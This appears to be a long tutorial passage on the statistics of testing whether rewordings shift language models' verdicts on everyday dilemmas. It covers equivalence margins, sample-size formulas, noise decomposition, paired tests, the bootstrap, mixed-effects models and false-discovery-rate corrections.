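Helm and Priebe model each wording as adding two amounts to a simulated shopper's log-odds, one that is the same for every shopper and one that differs between shoppers. The shared amount was above zero for most of the ten language models they tested. The constant push in the table is thus a simplification, because a real rewording may push different questions by different amounts.

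Log-odds also make it easier to compare shifts across temperatures. For a one-token verdict with two possible answers, the log-odds at temperature T are the log-odds at T = 1 divided by T. Multiplying a shift in log-odds by the temperature therefore removes the effect of temperature, which doesn't work for a gap in percentage points. In the friend's question, the shift is 0.98 at T = 1 and 1.96 at T = 0.5, and both give 0.98 when multiplied by the temperature.

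However, log-odds are hard to estimate near 0% and 100%. If a tester gets 95 approvals out of 100 on the source and 97 out of 100 on the follow-up, the 95% interval for the change in log-odds runs from about −0.9 to +2.0. If either prompt gets 100 approvals out of 100, the estimate is infinite. Testers who can read the token probabilities, as Yang and colleagues could, avoid most of this problem.

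### A model that splits 50–50

A model that answers "acceptable" half the time to every version of the friend's question satisfies the invariance relation perfectly, because the wording has no effect on how often it gives that answer. Yet two users who send the same prompt will get opposite verdicts half the time.

One can argue that this model is already as inconsistent as it could be, since self-agreement can't fall below 50% when there are two possible answers. A user who gets contradictory advice also has no reason to care whether the wording or chance caused it. A tester who takes this view can treat repetition as its own metamorphic relation, with a follow-up prompt identical to the source, and require a minimum self-agreement.

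A model's answers may also vary from call to call because of real uncertainty about a question on which people disagree, since a one-word answer leaves no other way to show it. Setting the temperature to zero would hide the uncertainty without resolving it.

The weakness of the second argument is that each user sees only one verdict, not the distribution. If a confident explanation comes with that verdict, the user can't tell from the answer that the next user may read the opposite. The tester can investigate by adding a third option, "it depends". If the model then chooses that option almost every time, the forced choice probably caused the split. If it still gives "acceptable" and "unacceptable" equally often, each with confident reasons, the claim of honest indecision is hard to defend. This is evidence rather than proof, because the extra option changes the question.

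The second argument is weak for questions with a right answer, because a model that gives the correct dose of a medicine in half of its calls is unreliable. For dilemmas, it is best to report self-agreement next to the verdict on the relation, so that readers can apply the standard that suits their purpose.

### A threshold from noise

Many testers set the threshold by asking how large a gap chance could produce. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, did this for a test in which models count objects in photographs. They ran six models three times under each of three conditions and found that accuracy varied between identical runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.70 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of σ√2, and chance keeps it within 1.96 standard deviations about 95% of the time. The smallest gap they treat as real is therefore

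$$1.96 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.93 \text{ points}.$$

The researchers pooled data from all the models because three runs of one model give a very uncertain standard deviation. But the standard deviations differed a lot between models. Kimi K3's was 1.26 points under the plain question. If that is its true value, two identical runs would differ by more than the pooled threshold of 1.93 points about 28% of the time. The pooled threshold is stricter than necessary for the main results, which average three runs. The equivalent threshold for those averages is about 1.1 points.

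This kind of threshold shows which differences the data can resolve, not which ones matter. In the friend's question, with approval at 80%, the smallest resolvable difference is about 11 points with 100 calls per prompt and 1.1 points with 10,000. A tester who used this threshold to define a violation would accept a 5-point shift with 100 calls per prompt but call the same shift a defect with 10,000.

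A gap above the threshold can also be hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues changed "are there" to "are visible" in the counting questions, the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash rose by 6.69 points in a single run, more than three times the threshold. They acknowledge that "visible" may change which objects a person would count, so exceeding the threshold rules out chance but doesn't show whether the model made an error.

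### Equivalence tests and three verdicts

Alternatively, the tester can base the threshold on the consequences of a shift. Before collecting data, the tester chooses an equivalence margin, the largest shift to treat as unimportant. Choosing a margin of 10 percentage points means accepting that up to ten users in a hundred may get a different verdict because of the wording.

To show that a relation holds, the tester then has to rule out shifts beyond the margin in both directions, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the hypothesis that approval falls by 10 points or more, and the other that it rises by 10 points or more. If the data reject both at the 0.05 level, the tester can conclude that the true shift is inside the margin. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, the method "shifts the burden of proof", because too little data can no longer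 produce a pass.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The figure is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on its own side. The same interval can also show that a relation fails, which gives three possible verdicts:

- **Violated:** the whole interval lies beyond the margin, on one side.
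- **Holds:** the whole interval lies inside the margin.
- **Undecided:** the interval includes the margin's edge, so the data are compatible with both a small shift and an important one.

The chance of wrongly declaring a relation violated is then about 5% at most, and so is the chance of wrongly declaring that it holds.

Suppose the tester asks the model each version of the friend's question 100 times and gets 80 approvals for one and 60 for the other. The drop is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 32. The interval is well above zero, so the rewording almost certainly changed the answers. But it includes 10, so the tester has not yet shown that the change exceeds the 10-point margin. The 90% interval also includes the margin, though only just, since it starts at 9.6 points. The result is therefore undecided, and the tester needs more samples.

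| Calls per prompt | Approval on source and follow-up | 90% interval for the drop, in points | Significantly different from zero at 0.05? | Verdict with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% and 60% | −3 to 43 | No | Undecided |
| 100 | 80% and 60% | 9.6 to 30.4 | Yes | Undecided |
| 400 | 80% and 60% | 15 to 25 | Yes | Violated |
| 100 | 80% and 78% | −7 to 11 | No | Undecided |
| 400 | 80% and 78% | −3 to 7 | No | Holds |
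| 10,000 | 80% and 78% | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Holds |

In the last row, the rewording has a real effect that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, contains examples. With a margin of 10 points, 12 models did equally well in both languages. Four of them showed statistically significant differences, but none larger than 4.8 points.

More calls don't always settle an undecided case. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* points out that the sample needed to show equivalence grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. If the rewording lowers approval by exactly the 10-point margin, most tests will stay undecided however many calls the tester makes. The tester can then report the interval without a verdict.

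The intervals in the table come from the usual approximate formula, which fails when a model's answers never vary. If both prompts get 20 approvals out of 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width, and the tester would conclude after only 40 calls that the relation holds. Newcombe's interval, which allows for answers that have not yet appeared, runs from about −12 to +12 points, so the correct verdict is "undecided".

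### Choosing the margin

The result can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models built in slightly different ways, using a standard measure of prediction error. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that small changes in the margin could greatly change the share of tests that showed equivalence. A tester who sets the margin after seeing the data can therefore often choose the result.

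Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that. *NOLLI* uses 10 points because the researchers had already allowed that tolerance when sorting puzzles by difficulty. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gap between its stronger and weaker groups of models was 30 to 48 points. It also repeats the analysis with margins of 3 and 7, which is a good habit because it shows whether the conclusion depends on the exact number.

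These reasons mostly compare the margin with other differences in the same study. For moral advice, the tester can instead ask how many users in a hundred could acceptably get a different verdict because of a trivial change in wording. Ten may be tolerable for a question about a white lie but far too many for a question about whether to report abuse. No calculation can supply that number, so the tester should state it and give reasons, so that others can dispute it.

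A margin in percentage points works badly for rare but serious answers. If a rewording raises the rate at which a model approves of poisoning someone from 0.1% to 1%, the shift is 0.9 points, well inside a 10-point margin, but approval has become ten times as common. A margin on the log-odds scale would catch this, since the log-odds rise by 2.3. An upper limit on the approval rate for every version of the prompt would also catch it.

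Some relations need only one of the two tests. If the relation is that mentioning the cost to the friend should not raise approval, a large fall does not violate it, so the tester only has to rule out a rise larger than the margin.

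## How is a relation judged over many prompts, and how many samples does that take?

A margin defines a violation for one pair of prompts, but testers usually have many pairs. Suppose a tester has written 500 everyday dilemmas, each with a follow-up that swaps the clauses. The answers can support a claim about one pair (reordering lowers approval by 20 points in the friend's question), about the suite (it lowers approval by 3 points on average over these 500 dilemmas), or about all dilemmas of this kind, including ones users have not yet typed.

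For a claim about one pair or about the suite, the only sampling error comes from the randomness of the model's answers, and more calls reduce it. A claim about all dilemmas of that kind has a second source of error, because another 500 dilemmas would have given a different average. Repeating the same prompts doesn't reduce this error. The broader claim also requires the suite to resemble a random sample of such dilemmas, and no formula can correct for a tester having written none about medicine.

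### How many calls a single pair needs

Let *p* and *q* be the true approval rates for the source and the follow-up. To detect the difference at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big]}{(p-q)^2}$$

calls to each prompt. The 1.96 comes from the cut-off and the 0.84 from the power. For 80% against 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 calls. With 20 calls the power is only 29%. Fisher's exact test, being more cautious, needs about 90 calls for the same power.

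To show that the shift lies within an equivalence margin *m* when the true shift is zero, the number is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

| What the tester wants to show | True approval on source and follow-up | Calls to each prompt for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| The rewording has an effect | 80% and 60% | 80 |
| The rewording has an effect | 80% and 70% | 290 |
| The rewording has an effect | 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
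| The drop is larger than 10 points | 80% and 60% | 250 |
| The shift is within 10 points | 50% and 50% | 430 |
| The shift is within 10 points | 80% and 80% | 270 |
| The shift is within 10 points | 95% and 95% | 80 |

A model whose answers split near 50% needs about five times as many calls to pass the same equivalence test as one that nearly always gives the same answer. If the rewording has a small effect, the test needs even more calls. Near 50%, showing that a true shift of 5 points lies within a 10-point margin takes about 1,200 calls for each prompt.

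At 80 calls per prompt, the suite of 500 pairs would require 80,000 calls. Testers who mainly want an overall result for the suite therefore call each prompt a few times and rely on the average. They then need to know how much each source of error contributes.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the error in an evaluation into two parts. Prediction noise comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. Data noise comes from having drawn these questions and not others, and it exists whenever some questions are harder than others. The variances of the two add up to the total:

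$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\text{expected score of a question})}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\text{average variance within a question}}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise, but only adding questions reduces data noise. Data noise can be ignored when the goal is to measure answers to those particular questions, as in Wang's example of a driving-theory test with a published list of questions. The same would be true if a regulator published a fixed list of dilemmas.

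The method of comparison matters on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Wang calculates how large the gap between two models' scores must be to be significant when each model solves about half of the problems.

| Method | Smallest significant difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Compare the two overall scores, one answer per problem | 11 |
| Compare the overall scores, averaging many answers per problem | 8 |
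| Compare the models problem by problem, one answer each | 8 |
| Compare problem by problem, averaging many answers | 2–4 |

Pairing helps because two models tend to do badly on the same problems, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of problem difficulty. The remaining variation is mostly prediction noise, which averaging removes. On HumanEval, either step alone helps little, but together they cut the smallest detectable difference by a factor of about three to six.

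Wang measured the noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On the mathematics test MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. The balance depends on temperature. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, prediction noise dominated at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

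That is also why lowering the temperature is a poor way to save calls. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test in which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero each chance becomes 0 or 1, so the prediction noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the same questions cannot reduce it.

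Wang's measurements all compare models and score answers as correct or incorrect. The same arithmetic applies to a metamorphic test, with the source and follow-up prompts in place of the two models and the shift in approval in place of the difference in scores. Data noise is then the variation in how much a rewording shifts approval from one dilemma to another. Wang's proportions of data noise and prediction noise may not hold here. Data noise is probably small, because both prompts in a pair go to the same model and describe the same dilemma, and prediction noise is probably large, because models' answers to dilemmas are often split. But nobody has measured this for value judgments on a scale close to Wang's.

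A comparison of prompts by Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, gives some idea of the size of prediction noise. Kassis tested five system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's question) on the same science questions with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In three runs of 280 questions, a long professional profile scored 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 points higher than "You are a helpful assistant". In a separate test, in which the model used software tools to work on 60 bioinformatics problems, the profile scored 11.7, 18.3 and 0.0 points lower. The average over those three rounds was a 10-point loss, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 16.7, but a team that had run only the third round would have reported a tie.

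Three totals are too few to estimate the noise well. The standard deviation of the first three differences is 0.94 points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 6. Wang recommends computing the variance within each question and averaging over questions. In his simulation with 100 questions and five runs, this estimate had about 500 times less variance than one based on the five totals. The method requires keeping every answer, not just each run's score.

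### Flips in opposite directions

Many researchers compare paired answers with McNemar's test. It ignores the pairs that agree and counts the flips in each direction, *b* one way and *c* the other. If the rewording has no average effect, the two counts should be about equal, and the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

In the study by Jiang and Zhai, GPT-5-mini answered 1,800 ordering puzzles in two equivalent wordings. It went from right to wrong on 278 and from wrong to right on 314. The difference of 36 gives a test statistic of 36/√592, or 1.48, and a p-value of about 0.14. Accuracy was almost the same under the two wordings, at 70% and 72%, and the shift is not significant. Yet the model got exactly one of the two versions right in 592 pairs, about a third of the total.

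McNemar's test was suitable here for checking whether one wording produces more right answers than the other. For value judgments, the same test would check whether a rewording makes the model more approving on average. But an invariance relation requires the answer distribution to stay the same for every dilemma. If a rewording raises approval by 20 points in half of the dilemmas and lowers it by 20 points in the other half, the relation fails for every dilemma, but McNemar's test will usually detect no difference.

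The large number of flips doesn't prove that the relation failed either, because noise alone produces flips in both directions. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini the original wording twice, its answers disagreed in about 25% of cases, so most of the 592 flips could be noise. Neither the count of flips nor McNemar's test can distinguish noise from real shifts in opposite directions.

Other paired tests share the limitation of testing the average shift. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares evaluation results, offers a sign-flip permutation test. It takes the difference between two conditions on each item, reverses the sign of randomly chosen differences, and checks how often the average is as large as the real one. With 12 items or fewer, it tries every combination of signs. Kassis's permutation test swaps the two conditions within each problem, which is equivalent.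 Unlike McNemar's test, both permutation tests can use several repeats per prompt.

### Shuffling the answers within each prompt

To find shifts in either direction, the tester can use excess disagreement, which squares each shift before averaging. With two possible answers,

$$\text{average excess} = (\text{average shift})^2 + (\text{spread of the shifts})^2,$$

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true shifts from prompt to prompt. If half the dilemmas move up by 20 points and half move down by 20, the average shift is zero and the average excess is 4 points.

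The permutation test works as it does for a single pair, except that the tester shuffles answers separately within each dilemma and then recalculates the average excess over the whole suite. Shuffling answers between dilemmas would be invalid because dilemmas differ in how much approval they get. The sign-flip test, which swaps all of a dilemma's source answers with all of its follow-up answers, would not work either because the swap leaves the excess unchanged.

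This test needs more than one call to each prompt, because shuffling two answers can't change whether they match. With two calls to each, the tester can do it by hand. If all four answers to a dilemma agree, or three agree and one differs, the excess is zero however the tester divides them between the prompts. Only a dilemma with two "acceptable" and two "unacceptable" answers helps detect an effect. When the rewording has no effect, both "acceptable" answers come from the same prompt in one-third of such cases, so the tester can compare the observed fraction with one-third.

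Suppose the rewording lowers approval from 80% to 60% in 250 of the 500 dilemmas and raises it from 60% to 80% in the other 250. About 135 dilemmas will have a two–two split. Both approvals would fall on the same prompt in about 45 of these by chance, but the effect raises that to about 58. With this design, the test detects the effect roughly three times in four, even though the average approval rate does not change.

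A significant result shows that the rewording affected at least some dilemmas in the suite, but not which ones. The square root of the average excess roughly estimates the size of the shifts, here 20 points.

### Resampling whole scenarios

A claim about all dilemmas of a kind has to account for uncertainty from the choice of dilemmas. The bootstrap does this by treating the suite as a stand-in for the wider population. It draws 500 dilemmas at random from the suite's 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average shift. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval. The same draws give an interval for the average excess.

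Each draw has to take a whole scenario, with all its wordings and repeats. Six wordings of one dilemma tend to get similar answers, so they carry less information than six different dilemmas. If the correlation between any two wordings is 0.5, then 180 prompts made from 30 dilemmas carry about as much information as 180/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or 51, independent prompts. The tester also shouldn't resample the repeats within a scenario when measuring excess disagreement, because an answer drawn twice always matches itself, which inflates self-agreement.

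Counting related questions as separate observations can make the standard error much too small. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without grouping related questions. On MGSM, a mathematics test that contains the same questions in many languages, grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, grouping made it three times as large. A set of rewordings resembles a set of translations, so testers who count each rewording as a separate observation should expect to underestimate the standard error by a similar factor.

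Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the method to questions close to value judgments. One set has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether a model declines money, access or other advantages that its task doesn't require. Kaplan compared versions of a model before and after further training, not pairs of prompts, and resampled whole questions. He also had every model answer everything twice and compared the two rounds, which should show no difference. On this set, the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, as expected by chance.

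Kaplan reports the smallest change that each comparison could detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for a model that declined about 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models that declined 63% to 85% of the time. For the latter group, he estimates that detecting a 5-point change would have taken 50 to 140 questions. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. Better grading would have helped little, because the model that labelled the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability.

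Kaplan's pilot is also a reason to define the kind of prompt narrowly. It covered seven types of behavior, and the overall score did not change even though the scores for two of the types clearly did.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable with few groups. Kassis resampled topics only in benchmarks that had at least eight and otherwise resampled individual questions. The choice affected his result on a set of medical questions, where the professional profile lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The interval excluded zero when he resampled body systems but not when he resampled questions. Grouping usually widens an interval, so a narrower one may be an accident of having few groups. It makes sense to choose the resampling unit before seeing the data and to be wary of a conclusion that depends on it.

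### A mixed-effects logistic model

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of a rewording and its variation between dilemmas together. For dilemma *i*, it assumes that the probability of approval $p_i$ follows

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a_i + (\beta + b_i)\,x,$$

where *x* is 0 for the source and 1 for the follow-up. The number $a_i$ describes how far the model leans toward approval on that dilemma. The rewording pushes the log-odds by β on average and by an additional $b_i$ on dilemma *i*. The model assumes that the $a_i$ and the $b_i$ each follow a bell curve, and it estimates how wide those curves are. If the relation holds, β is zero and so is the width of the curve for $b_i$, usually written τ. In the example with shifts of 20 points in both directions, β would be zero and τ would be about 1, since each dilemma moves by 0.98 on the log-odds scale.

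This approach separates the effect of a rewording from the randomness in the model's answers, which flip rates mix together. It also handles unequal numbers of repeats, and a tester with several rewordings per dilemma can add a term for each one. But it assumes that the effects follow a bell curve, which will fit badly if a rewording leaves most dilemmas alone and reverses a few. The usual p-value for τ = 0 is too large, because the standard calculation ignores the fact that a width can't be negative. The tester also has to convert β back into percentage points before comparing it with a margin in points.

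The model can't be estimated from one call to each prompt. It has four unknowns (the average lean, its width, β and τ), but a pair of answers can come out in only four ways, which gives three independent frequencies. Two calls to each prompt give enough independent frequencies.

Mixed-effects models also correct a common error in reading the results for single dilemmas. A tester who picks out the dilemma with the largest observed shift will mostly pick out luck. The model pulls each estimate toward the average, and pulls harder when there are fewer calls. Suppose the true shifts have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15 points, and the average answer variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.2. On a percentage-point scale, the share of an observed shift to keep is then about

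$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2 + 2 \times 0.2/K},$$

where *K* is the number of calls to each prompt. An observed drop of 20 points after 20 calls becomes a best guess of about 11 points. After two calls, a drop of 50 points becomes a best guess of 5.

| Method | What it tests or estimates | Minimum calls to each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Whether the average shift is zero | 1 |
| Within-prompt shuffling of excess disagreement | Whether any dilemma in the suite shifted | 2 |
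| Bootstrap over scenarios | A range for the average shift, or the average excess, over all dilemmas of the kind | 1 for the shift, 2 for the excess |
| Mixed-effects logistic model | The average push and how much it varies | 2 |

### Dividing up 1,000 calls

A tester who can afford 1,000 calls to source prompts and 1,000 to follow-ups has to choose between many dilemmas and many repeats. Miller gives the necessary formula for comparing models and names competing prompts as another use. With *N* dilemmas, *K* calls to each prompt, a spread of true shifts *s* and an average answer variance *v*, the standard error of the average shift is

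$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + 2v/K}{N}}.$$

The table uses *s* = 0.15 and *v* = 0.2 and gives all standard errors in percentage points. For a claim about the suite alone, $s^2$ drops out of the formula. The last column shows how much the average excess varies by chance when the rewording has no effect.

| Dilemmas × calls to each prompt | Average shift, this suite | Average shift, all dilemmas of the kind | Average excess |
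|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Not measurable |
| 500 × 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 200 × 5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 50 × 20 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The precision of an estimate for the suite itself depends only on the total number of calls. For an estimate covering all dilemmas of the kind, it is better to spread a given total over more dilemmas, but making two calls per dilemma instead of one barely changes the standard error, which stays at about 2.1 points. The second call also lets the tester measure the noise floor, which is impossible with single calls. With 50 dilemmas and 20 calls each, the standard error rises to 2.9 points, so the smallest average shift that the test can reliably detect grows from about 6 points to 8.

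The excess column shows the opposite pattern, with detection improving as the calls are concentrated on fewer prompts. With a spread of 15 points and no average shift, the true average excess is 2.25 points. Two calls to each of 500 prompts will detect it less than half the time, five calls to each of 200 about four times in five, and 20 calls to each of 50 nearly always. A tester who mainly worries that a rewording makes the model more approving in general should use many prompts with few calls to each, while one who worries about scattered reversals should use fewer prompts and repeat each more often. Five repeats is a reasonable compromise at these values. It also saves labor compared with two repeats, because someone has to check that every rewording is harmless and there are fewer to check.

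If the suite can't grow, extra repeats are the only way to reduce the standard error. With 500 dilemmas, the standard error for all dilemmas of the kind falls from 2.9 points with one call to 2.1 with two and 0.9 with 20. Data noise keeps it from falling below 0.7. Miller advises adding repeats until the prediction noise is much smaller than the data noise, after which more repeats make little difference.

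Published sample sizes depend on assumptions worth checking. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and therefore suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. He mistakenly has pairing cut the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, but with the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, it falls to 1/12, so about 730 questions are enough. He also assumes no prediction noise, so even 1,000 questions are far too few for a test with one random answer per question.

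The tester can estimate *s* and *v* from a pilot, but must subtract the prediction noise from the raw variance of the observed shifts to get $s^2$. With two calls to each prompt and the values above, the raw variance would be 0.2225, of which 0.2 is noise. Wang shows that on MATH500, with five answers per question, estimates of data noise that skipped this correction were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The subtraction leaves a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so a pilot meant to measure the spread of shifts should use ten or more calls to each prompt, even if the main test will use two.

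## What happens when hundreds of relations are tested at once?

Testers who judge each relation separately will collect false alarms along with real violations. Suppose a suite has 200 relations, 20 of them truly broken, and the tester checks each one with a 0.05 cut-off and 80% power. On average, the tests flag 16 of the broken relations and 9 of the 180 sound ones, so 36% of the alarms are false. *P-values* (2016) calculates the same figure for any set of tests in which one effect in ten is real, and notes that most people expect 5%. The cut-off limits only how many sound relations are flagged, so the share of false alarms among reported violations can be higher than 5%.

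That share also depends on the power and on how many relations are broken. If only 2 of the 200 were broken, about 86% of the alarms would be false. If 20 were broken but the power were 30%, the tests would flag 6 real violations and raise 9 false alarms. Testing for a 20-point shift with 20 calls per prompt gives roughly that power.

A tester can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm across all the tests, which in this example is above 99.9%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the relations declared violated. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed this second rate in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), defining the share as zero when a suite raises no alarms. If every relation holds, the two rates are equal, because any alarm makes the share 100%. Otherwise, the false discovery rate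 is usually lower, and a procedure that limits only that rate can detect more real violations.

### Three procedures on ten p-values

The table lists p-values for ten relations, from smallest to largest, with the cut-offs that three procedures apply at the 0.05 level. Without correction, the tester would flag the first seven.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
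| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Flagged** | | **2** | **3** | **6** |

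Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the cut-off for each. With 10 tests, the cut-off is 0.005. The probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Here the fourth p-value exceeds its threshold, so the tester flags three relations.

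Even with the rising cut-offs, the chance of flagging any sound relation is at most 5%. Suppose six of the ten relations are sound and four are broken. The probability that any of the six sound relations has a p-value of 0.05/6 or less is at most 5%. If none does, the procedure can't flag a sound relation, because when it reaches the first one it has flagged at most the four broken relations, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/6. The same argument works for any number of sound relations. Holm's procedure flags everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so Holm recommends using it in place of Bonferroni's.

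The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts from the largest p-value and compares the p-value at rank *i* with a cut-off of 0.05 × *i*/10. It stops at the first p-value at or below its cut-off, then flags that relation and all those with smaller p-values. Here it stops at rank 6, since 0.029 is below 0.030. It also flags the relation at rank 5, even though that p-value, 0.027, is above its own cut-off of 0.025. If the tester flags everything up to 0.029, ten sound relations would produce 0.29 false alarms on average, which is just under 5% of the six flagged.

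Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Nine of the differences had p-values below 0.05. Three remain significant under Bonferroni's method and four under theirs. The fourth is the reduction in deaths, which the trial's paper had claimed without correcting for multiple tests.

In the suite of 200 relations, the procedures would give roughly these averages with the same number of calls, if all the tests were independent and all 20 violations equally easy to detect:

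| Procedure | Real violations flagged, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 8 | 0.4 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 4 | 0.05 |

Detecting 16 real violations again would take about 1.75 times as many calls with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and about 2.6 times as many with the Bonferroni correction.

### Release gates and searches for faults

If a company blocks a model's release whenever a test declares a violation, a single false alarm can block it wrongly. Limiting the family-wise error rate makes sense here, and Holm's procedure is the better of the two ways to do it. Engineers looking for faults can tolerate some false leads as long as most leads are good. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their procedure for this kind of screening, and give the example of testing chemicals as possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the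 next phase of research.

If a gate blocks only proven violations, a company still benefits from making few calls. A stricter gate would release a model only if every relation passes an equivalence test. This gate needs no correction for the number of relations, because a model with a broken relation can be released only if that relation wrongly passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

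Requiring every relation to pass makes a consistent model more likely to fail the suite through sampling noise. If each of 200 sound relations has an 80% chance of passing its test, the chance that all of them pass is practically zero. For a model that approves 80% of the time on both prompts, with a 10-point margin, a single relation needs about 270 calls to each prompt to have an 80% chance of passing. Giving the whole suite the same chance takes about 770 calls to each prompt.

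### Relations that share a source prompt

Testers often compare many rewordings with a single set of source answers, which saves model calls but makes the comparisons' errors correlated. Suppose a tester compares 20 harmless rewordings of the friend's question with the same 50 source answers. If the source happens to get 46 approvals instead of the expected 40, all 20 comparisons will tend to show a drop in approvals. When every prompt gets the same number of calls, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5.

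At the 0.05 level, the tester should still expect one false alarm among the 20 on average, but false alarms now tend to occur together. The chance of at least one falls from 64% to about 42%, while the chance of five or more rises from 0.3% to about 5%.

Bonferroni's and Holm's guarantees hold however the tests are related. The original proof of the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covered only independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence, including one-sided comparisons of several treatments with one control group. Rewordings compared with a shared source have the same structure. The paper left two-sided tests as an open question.

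*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) shows that the original procedure can exceed its stated rate for some correlated two-sided tests. *On Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing* (2023) had described a strong belief in the field that the guarantee also holds for two-sided tests, and proved it for a modified procedure that weights each test by its correlation with the others. The original procedure may still control the rate for rewordings with a shared source, but the tester can't rely on a general guarantee.

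Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a correction that works under any dependence between the tests. It divides the 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* for *m* tests. The correction is severe, with a divisor of 5.9 for 200 relations. In the list of ten p-values, only the smallest would survive, one fewer than under Bonferroni's method.

A simpler solution is to run the one-sided procedure once for rises in approval and once for falls, each at level 0.025. The proof for one-sided comparisons applies to each run, at least when there are enough calls for the usual approximations to hold, and the combined false discovery rate is at most the sum of the two runs' rates. If all the violations go in the same direction, this flags as many of them as the two-sided procedure does.

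Even a valid guarantee on the false discovery rate covers only the average over many test suites. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which all the tests are copies of one test and every null hypothesis is true. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at 5%, but whenever it falsely rejects one hypothesis, it rejects them all. A tester who finds a dozen violations that all involve the same source prompt should therefore collect new source answers before believing any of them.

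Calling the source prompt more often reduces the problem. When *k* rewordings share a source, the standard error of each comparison is smallest, for a fixed total number of calls, if the source gets about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many calls as each rewording. With 16 rewordings and 1,000 calls, the source gets 200 calls and each rewording gets 50. At 80% approval, the standard error of each shift is 6.3 points, compared with 7.4 if all 17 prompts get 59 calls. The correlation between comparisons falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The tester should spread the extra source calls over the whole session so that they stay interleaved with the calls to every rewording.

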